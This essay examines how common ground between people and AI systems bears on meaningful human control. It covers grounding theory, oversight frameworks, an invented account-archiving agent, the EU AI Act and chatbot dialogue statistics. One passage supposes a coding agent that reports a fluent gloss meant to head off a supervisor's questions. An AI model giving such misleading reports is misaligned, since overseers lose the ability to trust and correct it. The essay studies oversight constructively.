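# Common ground between humans and AI systems and its role in meaningful human control

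## What common ground is and what meaningful human control asks for

Common ground is the body of knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two parties share and know that they share. The term comes from the philosophy and psychology of conversation, where researchers use it to explain how people understand each other quickly and with few words. Meaningful human control is a newer idea from arms control. It holds that people should keep real influence over what an automated system does and should be able to answer for it. Both ideas apply when an AI system proposes something and a person must approve or reject it. For example, a doctor can tick a box to approve a suggested dose without knowing what the system took the patient's problem to be. Whether her approval amounts to control seems to depend on the common ground between her and the system.

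### How a remark becomes common ground

In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) define common ground as mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions, and they hold that all collective action depends on it. Two pianists playing a duet, for example, must have the same piece in mind (coordination of content) and continually adjust to each other's tempo and volume (coordination of process). People in conversation must also coordinate both content and process.

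Saying something is not enough to make it common ground. In one exchange, which Clark and Brennan take from a corpus of recorded British talk, Alan asks Barbara "do you and your husband have a car", stumbling over the last word. Barbara pauses and repeats the end of the question, "have a car?" Alan says "yeah", and Barbara answers "no". With his first line, Alan had uttered a question but had not yet succeeded in asking Barbara anything. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, split a contribution like this into two phases. In the presentation phase, Alan presents an utterance to Barbara, and in the acceptance phase, she gives evidence of how well she has understood it. Here the acceptance phase includes her query and his repair, and it ends only when she begins an answer that he does not correct.

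Grounding means establishing that the listener has understood. (AI researchers often use the same word for linking words to things in the world.) Understanding is never perfect, so people stop when they meet what Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion, which requires each party to believe, and to believe that the other believes, that the listener has understood well enough for the current purpose. The standard therefore varies with the purpose. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back word for word more than 70% of the time, which would be unusual in gossip. Two partners can also hold different standards. Clark and Brennan imagine a father teaching his five-year-old son to work a machine, where the son is satisfied long before the father, who keeps testing him. A person and an AI system may well differ in the same way, though it isn't obvious which of them should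 hold the stricter standard.

Speakers look for positive evidence that they have been understood, as well as negative evidence such as a "pardon?" or a puzzled look. Many theories of discourse assumed that speakers watch only for negative evidence, so that whatever nobody objects to goes into the common ground. Clark and Brennan think this standard is too weak, because people would then accept a good deal that they have little reason to accept. Clark and Schaefer list five kinds of positive evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest: the listener keeps paying attention, moves on to a relevant next contribution, nods or says "uh huh", demonstrates what she has understood (by a paraphrase, say), or repeats the words verbatim. A caller who repeats a telephone number shows that she heard the digits, which is all the operator wants to know, but a person can repeat an instruction perfectly without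 understanding it. For anything more complicated than a number, a paraphrase looks like the better test.

Another of Clark and Schaefer's exchanges shows why a fluent reply alone is little evidence of understanding. One speaker asks who evaluates a property, and the other answers that the surveyor for the building society does. The answer is relevant and confident, but the first speaker had meant to ask who decides the asking price. He says so and gets a new answer. Only he could catch the mistake, since the second speaker thought she had understood him. He could do so only because her answer showed how she had interpreted his question.

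All this checking takes effort, and people ration it. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, describe partners who repair, expand or replace a phrase until both accept it, and who try to keep their joint effort as small as possible. This is the principle of least collaborative effort. It explains why speakers so often produce sloppy descriptions. Someone trying to pick out an abstract figure said "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with a question in his voice. A perfect description would have cost him more than it cost the pair to let his partner confirm or replace a rough one. (When two partners keep such a phrase for later use, psychologists speak of a conceptual pact.)

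The effort each kind of checking takes depends on the medium. Face to face, a well-timed "okay" takes almost none. Clark and Brennan note that it takes more when two people type to each other, because it is hard to time and may interrupt, although typed words have the advantage of staying on the screen for a while. People who work with a chatbot are in much the same position, so they probably check less than they would in speech. The least effort two partners need to reach acceptance may also be less than the effort needed to catch an error.

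### Knowing that the other knows

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) opens with two scenarios that show what "and know that they share" adds to the definition. In the first, Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men have the information, but neither knows that the other has it. In the second, Betty sends one message to both, and her visit is common ground between them.

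The simplest formal model of common ground misses this difference. Robert Stalnaker, the philosopher who did most to make the term standard, represents the state of a conversation by a set of possible worlds, or complete ways things might be. Stephenson (2009), in lecture notes for an MIT course, distinguishes his two terms: the common ground is a set of propositions, and the context set is the set of worlds compatible with all of them. An assertion is a proposal to shrink the context set. If C is the context set and q is the set of worlds in which the asserted sentence is true, accepting the assertion replaces C with the intersection C ∩ q, and rejecting it leaves C unchanged. Suppose Betty and Barney agree that today will be dry but haven't settled whether it will be warm enough to swim. C then contains warm dry worlds and cold dry worlds. If Betty says it will be warm enough and Barney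 accepts this, only the warm dry worlds remain. The model gives the same set of worlds for two people who happen to believe the same things as for two people who have discussed them.

On Stalnaker's account, a proposition can also enter the common ground without anybody believing it, as long as the parties accept it, meaning that they treat it as true for the purposes of the conversation. Almotahari and Glick (2010) quote his example, in which Alice presupposes something false and Bob lets it pass because correcting her would derail the conversation. A user does the same when they notice a wrong assumption in an AI system's draft but say nothing so as to get on with the job. This bears on control because later steps can then build on the assumption.

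To separate common from merely shared information one needs layers of knowledge about knowledge. On the definition that Clark and Marshall, in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, take from the philosopher Stephen Schiffer, A and B mutually know that p if and only if:

1. A knows that p, and B knows that p.
2. A knows that B knows that p, and B knows that A knows that p.
3. A knows that B knows that A knows that p, and B knows that A knows that B knows that p.

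And so on without end. (Other writers call the same thing common knowledge.)

Stopping after the second line is not enough, as Clark and Marshall show with a story about a Marx Brothers festival. Ann and Bob read in the morning paper that the Roxy cinema is showing *A Day at the Races* tonight, and they talk about it. The late edition corrects the film to *Monkey Business*. Bob sees the correction and circles it in red. Ann later comes across the page and recognises his circle, but Bob doesn't know that she has seen it. She then asks him whether he has ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight. Both of them know which film is on, and Ann knows that Bob knows. Bob will probably still take her to mean *A Day at the Races*, because he thinks she is going by the early edition. Letting Bob find out that Ann has seen the correction fixes this case, but the problem returns in a further story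 where Ann spies on Bob as he finds out. The same method can be used to defeat every further fix.

This creates a processing paradox. If Ann has to verify every line, and each line takes some time, she can never finish, yet people produce phrases like "the movie at the Roxy" in a second or two. Cutting the list short doesn't help much. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts 30 propositions for two people at four levels of "everyone has the information that everyone has the information" (2 + 4 + 8 + 16), and more than 11,000 for a group of ten.

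Clark and Marshall propose that people look for one good piece of evidence from which they can infer the whole list, rather than working through it. The evidence may be that both were present together. If Ann and Bob had stood over the late edition side by side, each plainly aware of the other, they would have had nothing left to check. It may be earlier talk, since both can draw on whatever one has said and the other has accepted. Or it may be membership of the same community, as when two paediatricians who have just met take each other's medical training for granted. The philosopher David Lewis had already given the idea a finite form. Some event b, such as reading the page together, makes p common ground if both have reason to believe that b happened, b indicates to both that both have reason to believe this, and b indicates to both that p.

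Philosophers still disagree about how much of the infinite list is real. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the objection that people lack the time to process every level is weaker than it looks, because a single short formula can represent all the levels at once. The difficulty is whether anyone could have infinitely many beliefs. Lewis's version avoids this because it concerns reasons to believe, and a person can have a reason to believe something without ever forming the belief. This is a problem for control, because an operator with the manual on her desk has reason to believe everything in it about how the system fails, but that will help her little during a failure if she hasn't opened it.

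The Open Encyclopedia's entry on common ground is sceptical that a machine can share it. According to the entry, chatbots have no biography to draw on and belong to no cultural community beyond that of English speakers, so a nuclear physicist will wonder whether she can talk to one about leptons as she would to a colleague. This seems too strong when the evidence for common ground is earlier conversation, since some systems can use the record of what was said. Inferring common ground from community membership is shakier. A stranger who uses a surgeon's vocabulary correctly probably also has a surgeon's training and sense of what matters, but nobody knows quite which of these inferences hold for a language model. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, doubt that mutual knowledge and belief are the right target for people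 and language models. A model can perform grounding acts, such as settling on the user's name for an object, just by repeating words, without any shared plan or goal.

A behavioural reading of common ground, which leaves open whether the system believes anything, is probably enough for questions about control. Three things matter for these questions: whether the system's actions change with what the person has shown she knows and wants, whether she is right about what the system is working from, and whether each has given the other usable evidence of this.

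### Shared mental models, situation awareness, transparency and trust

Research on people and AI systems often conflates common ground with several related concepts that serve some of the same purposes. Each of these can be present without common ground.

People have a shared mental model when they understand the task and the team in similar or compatible ways. Two nurses might learn the same resuscitation protocol at different hospitals, yet each assume that the other learned a different one. Their models match, but neither nurse can rely on this, so they will waste time spelling out steps they both know by heart.

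Situation awareness means knowing the current state of a task and how it is likely to change. People can have it without having common ground. Suppose two drivers approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends at dusk with their lights off. Each sees the other car and the ice on the road, and each believes the other driver hasn't seen him. Both are aware of the danger, but neither can tell whether the other will brake. Experiments also support separating the two notions. Poelitz and colleagues report work by Gergle and colleagues in which visual information helped partners follow the state of a task even when it didn't help them ground what they said, for instance because they saw the workspace from misaligned angles.

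A system is transparent to the extent that people can inspect how it works. A bank could make its credit-scoring model transparent by publishing every weight, even if the loan officer who signs off on the model's decisions has never looked at the weights and couldn't understand them. In Clark and Schaefer's terms, the bank has made a presentation that she never accepted.

Trust is the easiest to confuse with common ground because both can lead a person to say yes. A patient who trusts her surgeon may sign a consent form without reading it. Her trust may be justified, but she still doesn't know what he is going to do. If he has mixed up her left and right knees, signing the form won't prevent the mistake.

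These distinctions matter when interpreting evidence. *Unconfounding Common Ground*, a methodological paper in the journal *Discourse Processes*, sets a strict test for demonstrating an effect of common ground. The experimenter must hold the information constant and vary only whether it is common ground. Suppose that people who see an AI system's reasons make better decisions than people who don't. The extra information alone could explain the difference.

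### Meaningful human control

The demand for meaningful human control came out of the debate on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. According to Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* (winter 2024), Richard Moyes, director of the disarmament NGO Article 36, coined the phrase. It took hold in the talks between states in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Moyes and the researcher Heather Roff then worked out what such control would need: predictable and reliable technology, transparent systems, users with accurate information, a chance for timely human action, and mechanisms for accountability.

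The word "meaningful" rules out the case in which a person simply approves whatever the machine suggests. Governments have disagreed about the rest. The United States opposed the term because it worried that the term would invite scrutiny of weapons already in service and that human checks would slow down systems valued for their speed. Roff herself later complained that people had come to hear the term as a demand for physical control, which can make an older, more harmful weapon look preferable just because somebody pushes a button.

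The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed a theory of meaningful human control in 2018. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) restate its two necessary conditions in *Meaningful human control*. The tracking condition requires the human-AI system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The tracing condition requires the system's behaviour to be traceable to at least one person who designs or interacts with it and has a proper technical and moral understanding of it.

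A thermometer illustrates both tracking and tracing. Its mercury column tracks temperature because it rises and falls with the temperature and doesn't move when only the humidity changes. In the same way, a person who always takes the better-paid job tracks money, whatever he says about job satisfaction. Tracing would fail if the column also jumped at random, or if the person reading it didn't know that mercury expands. It also fails when the supervisor of an automated car doesn't know the traffic rules. Critics have called meaningful human control ill-defined and not detailed enough to guide a designer. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues respond with four properties that are more practical, including that humans and AI agents should have mutually compatible representations.

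Neither tracking nor tracing explicitly requires common ground. A thermometer tracks the temperature without any shared understanding. Tracing requires understanding from at least one person, but that person may be an engineer far from the person clicking "approve", and one person's understanding is not by itself common ground between two parties. It is therefore unclear whether control needs common ground.

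The argument that meaningful human control requires common ground starts from correction. Someone who wants to change a proposal for her own reasons has to know what it assumes, and the system has to interpret her correction as she meant it. The speaker who asked about the property got his answer only because both of those things happened. The argument against starts from refusal, which requires far less shared understanding, since a person can switch off a machine without knowing what it was trying to do. But someone who understands nothing of a proposal can only refuse everything, accept everything or choose at random, and none of these makes the outcome respond to her reasons about the case. Approval becomes meaningful somewhere between understanding nothing and having grounded every detail. The principle of least collaborative effort suggests that people will stop checking as soon as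 the exchange runs smoothly, which may well be before they reach that point. How much must a person and an AI system share before the person's yes or no counts as control?

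## A theory of control that requires compatible representations

Designers who try to build tracking and tracing into a system soon need something like common ground. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues at Delft University of Technology derive four properties from these two conditions. Mutually compatible representations are the closest of the four to common ground, but they are weaker.

Both conditions go back to a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes their concept of "guidance control". A person has guidance control over an action if it comes from a mechanism that is her own and that responds to reasons for and against the action. A sleepwalker who knocks over a vase lacks this responsiveness, since no reason would have stopped him. Someone who acts on a hypnotist's suggestion may respond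 to reasons, but the mechanism belongs to the hypnotist. Tracking extends responsiveness to reasons from a person to a system that includes a machine, and tracing does roughly the same for ownership.

The step from conditions to properties is looser. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues started from the tracking and tracing conditions and brainstormed properties that would produce meaningful human control. They claim that a system that completely lacks any one of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, though a system with all four might still fall short. Each property comes in degrees. They illustrate the properties with two scenarios: a car that drives itself while its driver stays alert to take over, and a hiring tool that scores recorded video interviews by the applicants' faces, words and tone of voice. The scenarios clarify what the properties mean but aren't evidence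 that they produce meaningful human control.

### The four properties

**An explicit moral domain.** Car engineers already specify the roads, weather and traffic that an automated car can handle. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to specify what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. A hammer, for example, can be used as a weapon but shouldn't be. For the car, the relevant reasons might include safety, shorter journeys and independence for older people. For the hiring tool, they might include less discrimination and the applicants' say over how they present themselves. Tracking requires this specification because a system can respond to the right reasons only if somebody has worked out whose reasons count and when. It also helps with tracing, since people who know the limits know what they are responsible for. The limits will stay blurred because people disagree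 about morals, so people should decide whether to step outside them.

People and AI agents need compatible representations of the task, their roles, the desired outcome, their surroundings, and each other's abilities and limits. If these representations conflict, the system may stop responding to human reasons, which is a failure of tracking. In the car example, the driver may believe that the automation has control while the automation operates as if the driver has it. In the hiring example, the problem is how the tool represents "competence". The hypothetical tool is trained on interviews with current employees and their annual reviews, but the employer also wants a more diverse workforce. The tool will probably rate people as competent if they look and sound like staff who already get good reviews, which would defeat one of the employer's reasons for using it.

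**Responsibility matched to ability and authority.** Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt an ordering from earlier work on human-machine systems:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and they should have authority only over what they are able to control. Ability includes having enough time and the right tools, so a driver has too little of it if her car has no steering wheel or warns her only at the last second. A manager who signs off on the tool's recommendations without taking part in the assessment has authority without ability. Tracking depends on this property because a person's reasons can't affect the system unless she can act on them.

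**Links between the system's actions and responsible people.** This property comes from tracing, though Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that it may demand more than tracing originally did. The forward link requires anyone who makes a morally significant decision to know at the time that she is responsible for it, even if a machine carries it out. The backward link requires that the human decisions that led to any consequence be easy to find. For instance, if a car pulls over because it has detected an accident, it should remind the driver of her duty to help the victims.

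### An invented example

Suppose an AI agent looks after a company's user accounts. It asks Marta, the office manager, for leave to "archive the inactive accounts". Archiving blocks the owner's login and stops their email. Marta takes "inactive" to mean that the owner has left the company. The agent counts an account as inactive if nobody has logged in for 90 days. She approves, and the agent archives 400 accounts. Of these, 310 belong to people who have left and 90 to people on parental or sick leave. (The company and the numbers are made up.)

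The company did have a moral domain. Its policy allowed the agent to archive inactive accounts but prohibited it from locking out current staff. The agent archived accounts that it understood to be inactive, and locked out current staff as a result. An explicit boundary helps only if humans and the AI system interpret its wording in compatible ways, so the first property depends on the second.

The representations were incompatible, but neither side could detect this. The request Marta received was relevant and fluent, so she saw nothing to object to.

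She also had the authority to say no and all afternoon to do so, but she couldn't see which accounts the agent was referring to. By the ordering above, she shouldn't bear full responsibility for the 90 lockouts, although her name is on the approval.

The log records that Marta approved the archiving at 14:02, so the backward link leads to her. The forward link is broken because she did not know that she was deciding about people on leave. She knew only that she was responsible for closing the accounts of people who had left. A complete log can therefore connect an action to somebody who never decided on it.

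One more line from the agent would have prevented this: "That's 400 accounts with no login for 90 days, and 90 of the owners still work here." Like the mistaken answer about the surveyor, this line would have shown Marta how the agent had interpreted the word, and she would have corrected it.

### What common ground would add

The "mutually" in "mutually compatible" means only that the two representations fit each other; neither side needs to know that they do. Suppose Marta had approved the same request in March, when nobody was on leave. Everyone who hadn't logged in for 90 days would also have left the company, so her list and the agent's would have contained the same names. Their representations would have been compatible, and the archiving would have gone well. In June, after several people had gone on leave, the same request and approval would have locked them out, and nobody would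 have had any warning in March.

If the definition had been common ground, Marta would have known that the match depended on nobody being on leave, and she could have spotted the danger in June. Common ground would also have helped the agent. If Marta had only read the 90-day rule in the manual, she could have predicted what the agent would do, but the agent couldn't have told whether her approval was informed. With a record that she had seen and accepted the rule, the agent could have worked out how far her approval extended and when to ask again.

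Tracking requires the outcome to change when the relevant reasons change. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is correct only while the room stays at 20 degrees, and the March archiving was correct in the same way. Control therefore requires both a match between representations and some way to maintain that match or detect its loss.

Common ground can make representations compatible, but so can other things. Someone who presses "3" in a lift controls where it goes without exchanging any evidence of understanding with it, because engineers fixed the button's meaning and inspectors check that it still works. The company could likewise have defined "inactive" in its policy, built the definition into the agent and tested it. Common ground becomes necessary when nobody has fixed the meaning in advance, as is usual when a person and an agent make requests of each other in ordinary language.

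Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues come close to this. They say that human reasons change over time and across contexts, and that both sides must be able to update their representations. They also mention systems that use their behaviour to probe whether a person is aware of what the system intends before it commits. Such probing is a grounding act, though they don't call it that. It's hard to see how two parties could keep updating reliably without some evidence of each other's current understanding, so designers who take the second property seriously have reason to aim for common ground whenever the task is open-ended.

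Marta has to know what the agent means, and the agent's behaviour has to depend on whether she has shown that she knows. It may help if she can also rely on the agent having registered her answer, since she then needn't repeat it. Further levels of knowledge about each other's knowledge seem to do little for control, and the theory doesn't require the whole infinite series of them.

### Control by refusal

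The main objection is still that a person can exercise control by refusing, which doesn't require compatible representations. Marta could have said no, just as a passenger can stop a train with the emergency cord without knowing how the brakes work.

Refusal has an advantage over shared understanding because it doesn't depend on the system's cooperation. A system's evidence that it understands is only as reliable as its account of itself, while a power switch works even if that account is false. Designers can also set limits in advance. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention geofencing, which keeps a vehicle inside a permitted area, and flight envelope protection, which blocks pilots' commands that would take an aircraft beyond its safe limits. A cap of 20 archived accounts a day would have limited the damage from Marta's mistake even if nobody had discovered the two meanings of "inactive".

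But refusal works well only when there is a safe fallback. Leaving 400 accounts open for another week does little harm, but a driver who rejects her car's steering at motorway speed must do something else within seconds, and what she should do depends on what the car was reacting to.

A person also needs a reason to refuse. Marta had none, and the research suggests that her position is common. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Wrong suggestions significantly reduced the radiologists' accuracy, whatever their experience. In Poland, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019, and advisers had the formal power to override it. But they had heavy workloads, too little training and no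 clear guidance on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

The briefing takes four necessary conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues: the overseer must have a means of intervening, enough information to judge the system's decisions, real freedom to override them, and intentions that suit the role. A stop button meets only the first condition, and understanding the system doesn't guarantee the other conditions. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, staff had the power and understanding to override the system, at least in theory, but their managers wanted volume, and many notices went out without proper review.

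### Cybernetic and epistemic oversight

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, offers two terms for describing what goes wrong in cases like Marta's, and applies them first to language. Cybernetic language coordinates action, and it succeeds when the world comes to match the words, as with "pass the salt". Epistemic language coordinates understanding, and it succeeds when the words match the world and the hearer can check that they do, as with an explanation of why a proof works. Both are legitimate, but Lumbroso worries about language that looks like an explanation and serves only to win approval.

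He imagines two coding agents that both report, "I resolved the merge conflict by keeping the newer version" (a merge conflict arises when two sets of changes to the same code clash). One report is a true account, and the other is a gloss meant to head off questions. A supervisor can't tell which is which from the sentence alone. She can tell more if the agent adds that the older version still relied on a part of the program that no longer exists, because she can check that.

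Oversight divides in the same way. Cybernetic oversight checks only that somebody approved the output, while epistemic oversight also requires that people can retrieve the reasons and test them. Lumbroso defines a rubber stamp as approval that would have been the same whatever the content. This definition fits with tracking. The machine may respond perfectly to the supervisor's answer, but if she would have given the same answer to any content, her reasons don't affect the outcome.

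As a remedy, Lumbroso proposes that every consequential choice should come with the condition that would have changed it, stated so that a third party can test it. Marta's agent would have had to write something like "I would keep any account with a login in the last 90 days." Marta would have noticed at once that this condition had nothing to do with who worked there.

An agent can invent such a condition to get approval, so Lumbroso adds a test. A second reader sees only the record and predicts whether changing a particular fact would change the choice. The agent's model then runs afresh without the record, once on the original brief and once on the brief with that fact changed. Suppose that, according to the record, the agent spares the accounts of anyone still employed. The tester adds to the brief that an owner is on sick leave, and so still employed. If the agent archives her account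 anyway, either the record is flawed or the agent is unstable, and somebody should investigate.

Lumbroso's main example of failure comes from criminal courts in Virginia. Judges saw a ticked box recommending an alternative punishment for low-risk offenders, with the risk score itself buried in worksheets. They had to give written reasons only for sentences outside the guidelines, and the rules counted both following and ignoring the recommendation as inside, so nobody could audit why a judge had done either. The economists Stevenson and Doleac found that, at the same risk score, judges gave Black defendants sentences 12–24% longer than those they gave white defendants. Lumbroso acknowledges that the case doesn't show requiring reasons would have narrowed this gap, since people can also use reasons to rationalise. His examples of success come from his own work with AI systems and have no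 comparison group, so the proposal remains largely untested.

There is better evidence that explanations alone don't help. Lumbroso cites a study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In later work by Kim and colleagues, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency. The EDPS also reports that among 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, simple, easily read explanations of wrong recommendations made choices less accurate.

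Epistemic oversight still isn't the same as common ground. With a good record, an auditor could inspect Marta's decision a year later even if she had never opened the record herself. But in that case she would have shared no common ground with the agent when she clicked.

### The reply from tracing

Tracing gives a better answer to the objection from refusal, because it requires someone with both technical and moral understanding. A defender of refusal will say that this person can be an engineer, so Marta needs only the button.

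But the engineer who chose the 90-day rule knew exactly how the agent would pick accounts and didn't know who was on leave, while Marta knew who was on leave and didn't know the rule. Neither had the understanding that tracing requires, and counting their knowledge together doesn't change that. At least one of them needed to learn what the other knew. The engineer could have asked Marta about leave while designing the agent, or the agent could have told her the rule when it made its request. Either would have been grounding, the first between two people and the second between a person and a machine.

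This gives the argument from common ground to control its most defensible form. Often the person who approves an action has the relevant reasons, while the system has the details of what will happen. Her decision can then reflect her reasons only if she is right about what the system proposes. Her understanding must also stay accurate when the situation changes, so being right by luck isn't enough. She therefore needs evidence of how the system has interpreted the matter, and the system has to interpret her corrections as she means them. They need this mutual understanding only on points that could change the decision, and it must be more reliable when the stakes are higher.

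Control can work without common ground between the person and the machine if designers have settled the meaning beforehand, or if one person already knows both the reasons and the details.

### Five military patterns

*Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) argues that control is meaningful only when people have the mental resources to exercise it and the machine behaves predictably enough in its surroundings. The paper describes five team design patterns, each of which places different mental demands on people.

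| Pattern | How people exercise control | What they need | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | One person directs or supervises the machine as it acts | Situation awareness, including of moral and legal factors | A small reconnaissance drone |
| Distributed real-time | A team does this together | Situation awareness spread across the team | The crew of a Reaper aircraft |
| Prior | Someone gives precise instructions beforehand | Anticipatory awareness: foreseeing the morally important situations that may arise | The Harpy, which searches for a specified type of radar for up to two hours and attacks it |
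| Goal-based | Someone sets a goal and the machine chooses the actions | Anticipatory awareness, and an understanding of how the machine turns goals into actions | The fictional face-recognising drones of the film *Slaughterbots*, which fail the test |
| Human-machine teaming | Person and machine coordinate when needed and otherwise work apart | Justified trust in the machine as a team member | Soldiers and robot dogs searching a house (imagined) |

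Only teaming clearly requires common ground between person and machine. The Reaper's crew need it among themselves, since each of them sees only part of the situation. In the other patterns, the person has to understand how the machine behaves but not its inner workings, and the machine needs little information about the person. For example, a driver with a navigation system knows that it will follow the roads and obey basic traffic rules, and van Diggelen and colleagues think this kind of knowledge is enough.

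Here, prediction takes the place of common ground, and it works only as long as the user has foreseen what happens. In one of their examples, someone sends a drone to photograph a village along a route that avoids its sacred buildings. If the drone then meets a funeral procession, the plan no longer covers the situation, and the user may lose control. The designers of the Harpy reduce this problem by limiting its flying time, so that its user has to foresee only two hours. With the drones in the film, the user would have to predict how the machine treats bystanders, lookalikes and half-hidden faces, and van Diggelen and colleagues doubt that anyone could.

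That leaves teaming for complex and unpredictable settings. They considered teaming not yet feasible because the AI systems of the time showed only elementary team behaviour, although they saw some progress in large language models. Their advice to use the simplest pattern that suits the task is probably less dated than that judgement, since responsibility becomes harder to assign as control becomes less direct. For Marta, the simplest pattern would have been a precise instruction to archive the accounts on a list of people who had left.

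### Joint control and the purposes of control

Other writers also treat control as something that people and machines do together. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish draw on a review by Tsamados and Taddeo, who found that most work on control assumes a person supervises the system and steps in. Tsamados and Taddeo thought this model inadequate for the complex interactions between people and AI, especially with foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots.

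Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, makes joint human-machine control one of nine principles for putting the theory into practice. Besides tracking and tracing, the others are:

- distinguishing people close to the system's operation from those further away, such as regulators
- treating the system as a whole
- using the theory both to design and to evaluate
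- updating the system and its users
- involving a broad range of stakeholders
- building in redundancy

None of the nine principles mentions common ground. The nearest is joint control, which requires being explicit about who does what. Calvert's principle of updating also shows how the user's and the system's representations can stop matching. Users learn from experience, systems may learn too, and manufacturers update the software. Each change may improve control, but a user who got to know the old version can be wrong about the new one without noticing. If an update changed the agent's threshold from 90 days to 30, what Marta had established with it about "inactive" would be out of date.

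How much common ground is worth the effort also depends on what the control is for. Van Diggelen and colleagues list five purposes that people have proposed: making systems safe and precise, settling who is responsible, respecting morality and human dignity, giving people a democratic say and the chance to consent, and keeping institutions stable. For safety, a hard limit on the system may work better than a well-informed supervisor. Responsibility requires more common ground, because it's unfair to blame someone for a decision she didn't know she was making. For consent, the person who needs to understand the system is the one it affects, such as the employee who loses her account or the applicant who gets a score.

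### Nominal control and the EU AI Act

Diplomats discussing autonomous weapons have begun to use the term "nominal human control". Boardman and McNeish explain it as the risk that an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy a policy, or to absorb the blame, when she has little or no real influence. They set out six dimensions, developed by a NATO team, on which control can be stronger or weaker. Three concern power: freedom to choose among the available actions, the ability to change the system's behaviour, and time to decide. The other three concern knowledge: understanding the situation, understanding the system, and predicting what it will do. Marta scores well on power but badly on knowledge. An expert watching a system that acts in milliseconds would understand it but have too little time to decide, so her control would be just as nominal.

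Article 14 of the EU AI Act now addresses both the understanding and the power that people need to oversee high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output. Finally, they must be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system.

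These duties don't apply yet. An amending law has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, the National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to interpret the system's output correctly. That requirement would have covered Marta's trouble with "inactive" if archiving accounts counted as high-risk, which it probably doesn't. But the article doesn't require the system to show how it has interpreted her reply.

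## How often chatbots and their users check that they understand each other

Conversation logs can show whether chatbots give their users this kind of evidence in practice. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) counted grounding acts in three collections of English dialogue. WildChat contains conversations that people had with OpenAI's models and agreed to share in return for free access. The Bing Chat logs come from Microsoft's chat service, which also ran on OpenAI's models. MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the assistant, served as the comparison.

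### Eight acts in three groups

Shaikh and colleagues group the acts by what they reveal about how well the speakers understand each other. Advancing acts suggest that the speaker has understood and is moving on. Disambiguating acts occur when it is unclear whether the speakers understand each other. Speakers use addressing acts to respond to a misunderstanding that has already happened.

| Group | Act | What the speaker does |
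| --- | --- | --- |
| Advancing | Next turn | Does the expected thing, such as answering the question |
| Advancing | Acknowledgement | Signals understanding with "I see", or by repeating part of the request |
| Advancing | Follow-up | Asks for more, such as a longer version of a story |
| Disambiguating | Clarification | Asks what the other meant, or clears up a likely misunderstanding in advance |
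| Disambiguating | Over-response | Gives more than the other reasonably asked for |
| Addressing | Repair | Corrects the other's misunderstanding (JavaScript, not Python) |
| Addressing | Reformulation | Puts the same request in other words |
| Addressing | Restart | Leaves, and opens a new session within 30 minutes with the request corrected or reworded |

Over-responding does a similar job to the other disambiguating acts. For example, a user asks for a story, and the chatbot writes a guide to planning stories with a sample story attached. The chatbot has covered two readings of the request instead of asking which one the user meant, so the user has to pick out the part they wanted. The scheme has no separate label for paraphrases, which are stronger evidence of understanding, so the counts don't show how often anyone used them.

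GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled the turns. Three of the researchers labelled 108 messages from 30 dialogues by hand to check its accuracy. After a round of discussion, their agreement with each other had a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model had a macro F1 of 0.75 against their final labels. Macro F1 is the average over all labels of 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's uses of a label that are correct and R is the share of the label's true cases that the model finds.

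These figures are respectable for the scheme as a whole but weaker for clarification, where F1 was 0.67 on only seven examples. Much of the early disagreement among the researchers was also about whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up. A one-percentage-point gap between two clarification rates therefore means very little.

### What the logs contain

| | With a chatbot | With a human assistant |
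| --- | --- | --- |
| User turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| User follow-ups for each assistant follow-up | 15.6 | 1.7 |
| Assistant turns that over-respond | 45% | 5% |
| User turns that repair | 18% | 3% |
| User turns that reformulate | 5% | 4% |

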